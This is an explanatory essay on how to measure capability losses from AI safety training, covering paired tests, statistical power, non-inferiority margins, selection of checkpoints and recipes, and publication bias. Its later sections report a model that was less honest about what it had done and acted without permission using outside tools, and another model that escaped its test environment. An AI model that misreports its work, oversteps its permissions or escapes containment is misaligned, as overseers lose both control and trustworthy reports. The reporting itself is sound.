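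The finding that the bees ate more is less certain. Tyler and colleagues compared food consumption, time spent feeding and movement. Only consumption differed, and chance would produce a difference that large about 3.8 percent of the time. That meets the usual 5 percent threshold but not the 1.67 percent threshold that corrects for three tests. It is still reasonable to accept the result because food consumption was the study's main question. If the three measures had been equally important, the 7.5 percent figure would have needed a second experiment to confirm it.

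AI researchers often compare results without statistical tests. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16 percent used such tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results. A developer can still look for unexpected losses by searching widely on one model, then testing any apparent losses on another model with new prompts. The developer should also publish the measures that improved or stayed the same. If safety training had no effect and the developer ran 40 two-sided tests at the 5 percent significance level, we would expect about one false loss and one false gain. Reporting only the loss would make it look as if safety training had reduced the model's abilities.

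## How large a loss a test could have missed

Some morning glories survive glyphosate, the weedkiller sold as Roundup. *An examination of fitness costs of glyphosate resistance* (Debban, Okum and colleagues, 2015) tested whether this resistance makes the plants reproduce less. The researchers bred lines for higher or lower resistance over three generations, then grew 425 plants, including unselected controls, in a field without the herbicide. The resistant plants made about 10 percent fewer flowers and 6 percent fewer seeds than the susceptible ones. Neither difference was statistically significant, which means that chance could easily have produced differences that large.

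Resistance may still have reduced seed or flower production. The paper gives averages of 3,145 and 3,333 seeds, with the uncertainty of each. The 95 percent interval calculated from these figures runs from 7 percent more seeds in the resistant plants to 18 percent fewer. For flowers, it runs from 3 percent more to 24 percent fewer. The 9 percent seed loss from the *Arabidopsis* gene RPM1 is well within the first interval, so this experiment could easily have missed a loss of that size.

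Debban and colleagues also tested whether the seeds would sprout. About 62 percent of seeds from resistant plants germinated, against 71 percent from susceptible plants. Combined with the seed counts, these rates gave the resistant lines about 19 percent fewer viable offspring. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the germination difference narrowly missed significance and the unselected control plants had even more dead seeds than the resistant ones, which is odd if resistance was the cause.

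### The error in a score

A benchmark score has the same kind of uncertainty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that the test's makers could have written. A different draw would have given a different score. The *standard error* measures how much the score would typically vary between draws. For a model that answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, it is

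√(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of a 40 percent score on 30 AIME problems is √(0.40 × 0.60/30) = 0.089, or about 9 points. For a 56 percent score on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, it is √(0.56 × 0.44/198) = 0.035, or about 3.5 points. A 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors each way, so an AIME score of 40 percent is compatible with a true accuracy between about 22 and 58 percent.

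Even these intervals are slightly too narrow for small tests. In simulations from *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), 95 percent intervals for 100 questions contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time. The formula also fails at extreme scores. If a model solves all 30 problems, the standard error is zero, as though its ability were known exactly. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the *Wilson interval*, which for a perfect score on 30 problems runs from 89 to 100 percent.

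### Counting the answers that changed

Small percentage changes are easier to judge as counts of correct answers. In *Safety Tax*, one model's GPQA accuracy fell from 55.56 to 54.55 percent, or from 110 correct answers to 108, after training on reasoned refusals. Another model's AIME score fell from 40 to 30 percent, or from 12 problems to 9. The paper's tables have no error bars.

Both versions of each model answered the same questions, which makes a *paired analysis* possible. This analysis counts only the answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If training had no effect on accuracy, changes in either direction would be equally likely.

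The tables report only totals, but these are enough to show that neither fall could be statistically significant. The evidence for a loss on AIME would be strongest if three problems went from right to wrong and none went from wrong to right. If flips in either direction were equally likely, all three would be losses one time in eight. More flips, in both directions, would make the evidence weaker. On GPQA, the strongest case is two flips that are both losses, which would happen by chance one time in four.

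The same reasoning strengthens another of the paper's results. The model that lost three AIME problems also fell from 458 correct answers on MATH-500 to 437. It had started with only 42 wrong answers, so at most 42 could have become right while 63 became wrong. Chance would produce a split at least that lopsided less than 3 percent of the time. If fewer answers changed for the same net loss, the evidence would be stronger.

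The GPQA result is also poor evidence that reasoned refusals were harmless to the first model. If a tenth of its answers flipped between right and wrong, the 95 percent interval for the change in its score runs from a gain of about 3 points to a loss of about 5.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses paired analysis, which compares answers question by question, to test compressed models, which store numbers less precisely to save memory and time. When a model is right about half the time and a tenth of its answers flip between right and wrong, treating the two scores as independent overstates the standard error of their difference by a factor of about 2.2. Pairing avoids this without requiring more test questions.

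Answers that flip between right and wrong do not by themselves show damage. Two compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B flipped almost the same share of 25,282 answers, 8.7 and 9.0 percent. Losses and gains nearly canceled in the first, but in the second roughly 1,240 answers went from right to wrong and 1,040 from wrong to right, a highly statistically significant net loss of 0.79 percentage points. Running the unchanged model a second time also flipped 1.3 percent of the outcomes.

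*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, 2025) counts answers that change from right to wrong after post-training separately from those that change from wrong to right, because the total score can stay the same when a model forgets some facts and learns others. A researcher who does this for safety training should first test the original model twice, to see how many answers appear to be forgotten even though the model hasn't changed.

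### How many questions a one-point loss takes

*Power* is the chance that a test detects a loss that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions this takes, and for paired results with one answer per question it comes to approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × f/δ²

where *f* is the share of answers that flip and δ is the loss. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent threshold for significance, and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. With a tenth of answers flipping, detecting a one-point loss takes 7.85 × 0.10/0.01², or about 7,800 questions. (A researcher who looks only for losses and ignores gains needs about 6,200.)

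Turning the formula around gives the smallest loss that a given benchmark would reliably detect:

| Benchmark | Questions | If 10% of answers flip | If 25% flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 6.9 points | 10.9 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 6.3 | 10.0 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

AIME has only 30 questions, too few for this formula. Even in a one-sided test for losses, the smallest significant result is five answers changing from right to wrong and none changing the other way. A single pair of runs therefore cannot establish a fall of less than 17 points.

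These figures assume that the questions are independent, which is often untrue. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied a mathematics benchmark that generates many variants of each problem from a template. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates. A model that can solve one variant can usually solve the others, so extra variants add little information. The effect on a paired comparison may be smaller, because it depends on whether the *changes* cluster by template. Still, a developer can't get 7,800 independent questions by writing ten versions each of 780 questions.

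Developers can make a test more efficient, and run it with less computation, by dropping questions whose outcome doesn't change between runs. Kübler and colleagues ran one model ten times on MMLU-Pro and found 5,604 such questions. Dropping them almost halved the test but kept most of the questions whose outcome flipped when the model was compressed. A one-point loss on the full test becomes a larger loss on the shorter one, so the developer has to convert the result back to the full test's scale before reporting it.

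### Luck in answering and luck in training

A model can also give different answers to the same question. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine reasoning models 20 times each and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs, with the worst instability on AIME and another short contest. The upper figures are probably ranges rather than standard deviations, since the standard deviation of a score based on 30 independent answers can't exceed 9.1 points. Even 5 points is more than one AIME problem is worth. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that on a test this small, even two sets of five runs can give different results.

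Using more questions or sampling more answers to each one reduces this noise. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions and fairly erratic models, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Unlimited answers would lower it only to 6.6, because the choice of questions still adds noise. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) finds that answer noise is usually larger than question noise when similar models take the same test. On HumanEval, pairing results by question and averaging over answers together cut the difference needed for significance from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

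Random variation between training runs is harder to average away. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the random seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This spread was larger than every difference between datasets and recipes they had been trying to explain, and they withdrew five conclusions they had already written down. Part of the drop in the second run came from formatting, because the model often failed to write its answer on the requested line.

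A bad seed can lower many answers at once, so adding questions only measures the same unlucky model more precisely. If σ is the standard deviation between seeds and a researcher trains *r* models of each kind, the variance of the measured difference is roughly

f/n + 2σ²/r

With 7,800 questions and a tenth of answers flipping, the first term contributes an error of 0.36 points. If scores vary by just one point across seeds, the second contributes 1.4 points for a single pair of models. Reliably detecting a one-point loss would then take about 16 training runs of each kind, even with enough questions to make the first term negligible. With the 4.4-point spread across seeds that Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured, it would take about 300. Their figure is only a rough estimate because it comes from three runs, and other training varies less. *MoE-Sieve* (2026) compared a less resource-intensive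 form of LoRA training with the usual one, and eight pairs of runs were enough to confirm on two of its tests that the average difference was under one point.

A developer can check whether safety training weakened the model it plans to release by comparing that model with its earlier version on enough questions. To claim that the training *method* doesn't reduce capability, it needs several training runs with different random seeds, because the next run could turn out differently.

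### Testing whether a loss is small enough

An ordinary significance test assumes there is no loss and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. A developer hoping to find no loss therefore benefits from a small, noisy test. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), an audit of claims that compression is nearly lossless, rejects treating the failure to detect a difference as evidence that there is none, and points out that a small enough evaluation can't detect any difference.

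A *non-inferiority test* reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the loss is at least as large as some margin, and the developer has to show that it is smaller. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends this for a new model that has some advantage its accuracy score leaves out, such as lower cost. Safety is an advantage of the same sort. The test has three steps:

1. Before seeing any results, choose a margin and explain why a smaller loss would be acceptable.
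2. Give both models the same questions, then calculate the loss and its standard error from the paired results.
3. Calculate an interval of 1.645 standard errors on each side of the loss. If the whole interval is below the margin, the model passes. If the whole interval is above it, the loss is too large. If the interval contains the margin, the result is undecided.

The compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B provide one example of each kind. The losses and standard errors below come from Kübler and colleagues, and the one-point margin is only for illustration.

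| Version | Loss | Standard error | Interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit numbers | −0.04 | 0.19 | −0.35 to 0.27 | Passes |
| 8-bit working memory | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.48 to 1.10 | Undecided |
| 4-bit parameters | 1.73 | 0.22 | 1.37 to 2.09 | Fails |

In the middle case, the model almost certainly got worse, but 25,282 questions are too few to tell whether it lost more than a point. If the measured loss stayed at 0.79 points, it would take about 56,000 questions to tell. With a two-point margin, the same model would pass despite a real loss. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which tests how the software around a model affects its safety scores, reports such an effect, statistically significant but within two points of zero.

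An *equivalence test* is stricter than a non-inferiority test because it also rules out a large gain. In *MoE-Sieve*, the more efficient method scored 0.30 points higher than the usual one on a database task, but it failed an equivalence test with a two-point margin. The runs varied so much that the test couldn't rule out a gain of more than two points. That was the only reason it failed, and by the paper's figures it would have passed a non-inferiority test with the same margin. Non-inferiority is usually the relevant test for safety training, where the concern is lost capability.

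Researchers have to set the margin before seeing the results, because any result will pass if the margin is wide enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates the narrowest margin at which each of its results would have passed, but does so after the fact. It describes these margins only as limits on how large an effect could be, and treats a result with a very wide limit as inconclusive.

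Passing also means little if the benchmark could not have detected a loss. A developer can check this by giving the test to a slightly weaker model, such as the 4-bit version above. If the weaker model also passes, the test is too easy or the margin is too wide.

### Many benchmarks at once

Most reports average several benchmarks, which can give a few questions a lot of influence. In *Safety Tax*, training on reasoned refusals lowered one model's average over three tests by 7.1 points. Three AIME problems account for 3.3 of those points, because the average gives the 30 AIME problems the same total weight as the 500 in MATH-500.

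Pooling all the questions avoids this but lets the largest benchmark dominate. MMLU-Pro supplies nearly half of the 25,282 questions that Kübler and colleagues used. If a model lost ten points on a 198-question test in a pool of that size and nothing elsewhere, the pooled score would fall by less than 0.1 points. Kübler and colleagues therefore add two tests. One checks whether the largest drop on any benchmark is bigger than chance would produce, given the number of benchmarks. The other, *Fisher's method*, combines the evidence from the separate benchmarks. For one compressed model, the pooled loss was only 0.11 points and far from significant, but the two added tests gave results so extreme that chance would produce them only about 1.4 percent of the time. That would be a reason to look at the individual benchmarks before calling the model undamaged.

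To support a claim of non-inferiority on every benchmark, a model must pass the test on each one. This requirement doesn't increase the risk of a false pass, but it makes passing hard. A harmless change with an 80 percent chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only an 11 percent chance of passing all ten. A reasonable compromise is to set in advance a narrow margin for the pooled score and a wider one for each ability that users depend on.

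### What margin would matter

*Safety Under Scaffolding* uses a threshold of two percentage points, which its researchers consider the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. They also note that what a two-point drop means depends on the starting accuracy. A fall from 70 to 68 percent increases errors by about 7 percent, while a fall from 98 to 96 percent doubles them.

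The margin should depend on how the model is used. Someone who asks for help with an occasional email would not notice one more failure in a hundred. But an agent that has to get 20 steps right in a row finishes 82 percent of its tasks if each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, and only 67 percent if each step succeeds 98 percent of the time. A one-point loss on a test of single steps therefore becomes a 15-point loss on whole tasks.

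A developer might instead compare the margin with the progress it expects. If a new version usually gains three points on a benchmark, a one-point margin allows safety training to cancel a third of that improvement. A large gain in safety may justify a larger loss, which would be a reason to set a wider margin openly.

Small permitted losses can also add up. If a model goes through five rounds of safety training, and the test after each round allows a loss of less than one point from the round before, the model could end up nearly five points worse without failing any test. To prevent this, the developer can keep the version from before the first round and compare every later version with it.

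## How selection shapes which models and results are seen

Developers train more models than they release, and researchers run more experiments than they publish. If the models that are not made public lost more capability than the ones that are, the public record will understate how much capability safety training removes, however precise the tests are. Biologists have the same problem when plants and animals die before anyone can measure them.

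Morrissey's *Phenotypic selection* cites a plant study in which plants with larger flowers reproduced more. A botanist who looked only at the plants that flowered would conclude that natural selection favored large flowers. But the researchers had used groups of plants already known to differ in flower size, so they could work out which ones had died young. A disproportionate number of those had genes for large flowers and had matured too slowly to flower.

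Biologists call the individuals that die before measurement the *invisible fraction* or *missing fraction*. Jarrod Hadfield showed in 2008 that ordinary estimates can be biased when these early deaths are related to the trait under study. Mittell and Morrissey (2024), in *The missing fraction problem as an episodes of selection problem*, explain that this bias arises only when early survival depends on some trait that correlates with the one measured later. If a flood kills young plants regardless of their genes, the survivors are still a fair sample.

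The size of the bias follows from a short formula in *Detecting the "invisible fraction" bias in resurrection experiments*. In these experiments, biologists revive old stored seeds and compare the plants with their modern descendants. Suppose a seed's survival in storage depends on a seed trait *y*, and the biologist later measures an adult trait *z*. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The average of *z* among the survivors then differs from the original average by

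shift = G × β

where *G* is the genetic covariance between the two traits and β is the strength of selection on *y*. If *G* is 0.5 and only the half of the seeds with the highest *y* survive, β is 0.80 and the survivors' average is 0.40 standard deviations too high. The adult trait shifts even though it had no effect on survival. In the same way, a developer who discards models purely for being unsafe can change the average capability of those that remain, if safety and capability are related.

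The direction of the bias is hard to guess from the survivors alone. *Integrating viability and fecundity selection to illuminate the adaptive nature* points out that most studies of natural selection ignore early deaths. In one group of plants in that study, survival favored later flowering, but reproduction among the survivors favored earlier flowering.

### The best of ten checkpoints

A developer saves many checkpoints during safety training and usually keeps one. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true score of 55 on some benchmark, and each measured score contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The highest of ten normally distributed values is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will score about

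55 + 1.54 × 3.5 = 60.4

Suppose safety training lowers the model's true score from 60 to 55. If the developer measured the score once before safety training, the comparison will on average show a gain of 0.4 points.

The inflation grows with the number of checkpoints to choose from. It is 2.0 points with two, 4.1 with five and 8.8 with a hundred.

The 5.4 points for ten checkpoints is an upper limit, because it assumes that the checkpoints are equally good. If their true scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner would look 6.2 points better than average, and 1.5 of those points would be real, leaving 4.7 points of inflation. The noise is also unlikely to be fully independent, because all the checkpoints answer the same questions, and an easy set raises every score without helping one checkpoint beat another. If half the variance of the noise is shared, the inflation falls from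 5.4 points to 3.8.

The simplest remedy is to choose the checkpoint using one set of questions and report its score on another. Luck on the first set doesn't carry over to the second, so the new score will be about 55 and the loss will be visible again. Alternatively, the developer can choose the baseline in the same way, from ten checkpoints of a matched run without safety data. Selection then inflates both scores by a similar amount, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

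Choosing the checkpoint with the best *safety* score causes a different problem. It exaggerates how much safer the model became but leaves the capability score roughly unbiased, unless the two tests share a source of noise. Researchers can also create the first problem without saving any checkpoints, by trying ten learning rates for their own method but only one for the method they compare it with.

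### Recipes that never ship

A developer may also try several recipes for safety training, meaning different combinations of data, method and settings, and release only a model that came out well. Suppose its recipes cost 2 points of capability on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and it ships a model only if the recipe cost less than 1 point. If the costs are normally distributed, about 31 percent of recipes pass. The average cost among those is

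2 − 2 × (0.352 / 0.309) = −0.3

The fraction is the height of the normal curve at the cutoff divided by the area below it. A negative cost is a gain, so the public would see safety training that slightly improves models, although the typical recipe makes them worse.

If the developer measured the capability losses exactly, the gain is real, and people who use the shipped models lose nothing. To achieve it, the developer discarded about two recipes for every one it shipped and accepted the resulting delay.

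Whether the shipped models are less capable than models made without safety training depends on why some recipes score higher than others. Some may damage reasoning less because their refusals are better written. In that case, the search found a way to avoid the damage, and a developer who did no safety training would have no such damage to avoid. But if the variation comes from something unrelated to safety, such as a lucky learning rate, a developer without safety data could search for that too. By keeping the best 31 percent of its own recipes, it would gain 2.3 points on average, and the safety-trained models would still be 2 points behind.

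Noisy measurement makes the shipped models look better than they are. If each measured cost has an error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the recipes that pass will have an average measured gain of 0.9 points and an average true cost of 0.5 points. The developer would report its measurements accurately but mistake a cost for a gain. Testing the shipped models again on new questions would correct this error.

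### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The public rarely hears about discarded models, but it heard about one in September 2026. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but decided not to. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that it was better than earlier OpenAI models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But compared with its predecessor, it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

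GPT-6.1 Astra was therefore more capable and less safe than the model before it. A researcher following OpenAI's releases would have counted it as evidence that safety and capability conflict. With the model missing from the series, the two will look more as though they improve together. A safety bar tends to have this effect whenever it removes models that gained capability and lost safety.

This is still weak evidence that safety training reduces capability. Public accounts don't describe how the model's safety training differed from its predecessor's, and many other things presumably changed between the two versions. But the model's strengths and faults could plausibly be connected. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against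 unauthorized behavior. A model that never stops to ask permission will finish more tasks unaided. Training it to ask would probably lower its score on a test of unaided work, but some of the lost points would be for tasks it should not have finished without asking.

The reports also differ on what OpenAI gave up. NPR describes a delay, which would mean users get the model later. Zeff writes that OpenAI scrapped the release and will work on the safety of future models, which it expects to be even more capable. In that case, users would never get this model, but OpenAI could apply what it learned from building it to the next one.

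### Filters, monitoring and delay

OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. It describes several layers of protection, including alignment training, isolated environments for testing, monitoring, and safeguards that block some requests. Any of these can take time or money, but only training changes the model, so testing the model before and after safety training doesn't measure the time or money spent on the other layers.

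Several of these costs became visible during the summer. In June, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages and approve access one customer at a time, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because of the model's hacking ability, according to *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026). Later that month, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent of computing.

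None of these figures measures the capability cost of safety training, and adding them to it would exaggerate that cost. Each has its own test:

| Source of the loss | Example from 2026 | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | No matched comparison seems to be public for a leading model | Train matched models with and without safety data |
| Filters | Claude Fable 5 passes some requests to a weaker model | Test one model with its filters on and off |
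| Monitoring | About 20 percent more computing at OpenAI | Compare the computing needed for the same work |
| Delay | The slowed release of Astra | Compare the dates when users get the same ability |
| Discarded models | GPT-6.1 Astra | Count everything the developer trained |

Delaying a model's release can matter as much as lowering its score. If models gain 12 points a year on a benchmark and safety work delays each release by a month, users will always be about one point behind, even if safety training doesn't lower the models' scores. For a model that is unusually good at hacking, though, the month of safety work may be worth far more than a point.

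Filters can distort a benchmark in a way that resembles the missing fraction. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, one of its product managers told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with the release. Suppose a filter of this kind blocks 20 questions on a test of 200, and the model gets 80 percent of the other 180 right. An evaluator could then report any of three scores:

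- 80 percent, by leaving out the blocked questions
- 77 percent, by letting a weaker model answer them and get half right
- 72 percent, by counting them all as wrong

For studying the effect of safety training, 80 percent is the best estimate, provided that the blocked questions are no harder than the rest. They may well be harder, since filters look for advanced biology and hacking. A customer would get the 77 percent score from a product that switches models and the 72 percent score from one that refuses. A comparison between two releases means little if the evaluator scored blocked questions differently in each.

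### What researchers publish

Researchers who propose a new safety training method have a better paper if it causes no loss of capability, while those who write about the alignment tax have a better paper if they find such a loss. Both groups can be honest and still leave the public with the wrong impression, because disappointing experiments are less likely to become papers.

Suppose safety training causes a true capability loss of one point, and many teams measure it with a standard error of three points. Teams studying the loss publish only if it is statistically significant, which requires a measured loss of at least 5.9 points. About 5 percent of experiments find a loss that large, and the average among them is 7.1 points. Teams with a new method publish only if they find no loss, which happens in about 37 percent of experiments, with an average gain of 2.1 points. The two groups of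 published papers would differ by more than nine points on average, although every team studied the same training and measured it properly.

Real papers on the two sides also use different models, data and training methods, so selection is only one possible reason they disagree. It can't explain the largest results. *Safety Tax* reports a 31-point fall after training on short refusals, which is about ten times the standard error in this example and too large to be luck. But selection could easily account for differences of a few points between methods, especially when researchers are testing their own method.

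One way to look for this filter is to compare small and large studies. Small studies are noisier, so their results need more luck to pass and tend to be more exaggerated. Chang and colleagues adjusted their genetic correlations in a similar way, which weakened the average for survival. The literature on safety training may be harder to correct, because many papers give no standard errors and their methods differ so much.

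### When selection creates a trade-off

The filters described so far mostly hide or exaggerate a capability cost. Selection can also create a negative relationship between two otherwise unrelated qualities, as in the earlier example of decathletes with more than 8,000 points.

Suppose safety and capability are unrelated across all the models that developers train, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Developers keep a model only if the sum of its safety and capability exceeds a threshold. Among the models they keep, the correlation between safety and capability is −0.47 if half pass and −0.71 if only a tenth pass. An observer who saw only these models would find a strong trade-off, although any one of them might be made safer without reducing its capability.

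The same rule can hide a positive correlation. If the correlation across all models is +0.5, it falls to +0.04 among the half that pass. So when a survey of released models finds almost no correlation between safety and capability, as *PropensityBench* did, the correlation may still be positive across all the models considered for release.

This effect depends on letting strength in one quality make up for weakness in the other. If developers set separate minimums for safety and capability, unrelated qualities stay unrelated among the models that pass. OpenAI's comments on GPT-6.1 Astra fit both kinds of rule. NPR quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar," which suggests a minimum. It also reports that the company had to balance persistence against unauthorized behavior, which suggests a trade-off. Most developers probably combine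 the two, setting a firm limit on the worst behavior and using judgment for the rest. An outsider who doesn't know the rule can't tell how much selection has changed the correlation, or in which direction.

### Estimating what is missing

Mittell and Morrissey argue that biologists can often correct for the missing fraction, the individuals that die before a trait can be measured. One strategy is to record the trait that affected early survival in every individual, including those that later die. *Inference about quantitative traits under selection* describes a similar case in which breeders measure a second trait only in candidates whose first trait passes a threshold.

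When a developer gives many candidate models a short test and runs a longer, more expensive benchmark only on the best, the average benchmark score can overstate what the training recipe normally produces. Suppose the developer starts with 20 candidates and discards the lower-scoring half. The ten survivors average 70 on the long benchmark, and among them each extra point on the short test is associated with an extra half point on the long one. If the discarded models averaged four points less than the survivors on the short test, they would probably have averaged about 68 on the long benchmark, which would make the average for all 20 about 69. This estimate assumes that the relationship is the same below the cutoff as above it, and it would be rough because it is based on only ten models.

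The other strategy applies when nobody recorded the trait that mattered. Biologists can use relatives, because families in which many individuals die young show which genes are missing from the survivors. Training runs that share a recipe are a reasonable equivalent. Suppose a developer runs a gentle recipe ten times, losing one point each time, and a harsh recipe ten times, losing five. It keeps eight gentle runs and two harsh ones. The surviving models lost 1.8 points on average, but the average over all 20 runs is 3. A researcher who also knew how many times the developer had run each recipe could calculate the 3-point average from the survivors, as long as they were typical of their recipes. When they are not typical, the researcher also has to model how runs go missing, as *Quantitative genetic modeling and inference in the presence of nonignorable missing data* (2014) does for animals.

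Both corrections need information that developers rarely disclose. A *system card*, the report a developer publishes with a new model, describes the version it chose to release. Leading developers don't normally say how many checkpoints or recipes they tried, which scores they used to choose among them, or how the discarded ones performed. OpenAI explained what was wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra but doesn't seem to have published a full set of scores for it.

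Over-refusal rates have the same limitation. Customers can use Anthropic's low rates for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 to estimate how often those models will refuse harmless requests. The rates don't show how many the models would have refused with less safety training, or whether Anthropic rejected more cautious versions before release. Anthropic has helpful-only versions of its models, but it doesn't appear to publish their scores on ordinary benchmarks next to those of the released versions. Even an inexact comparison would be more informative than anything now public about a leading model, and Anthropic could publish the scores without giving anyone access to the helpful-only models.
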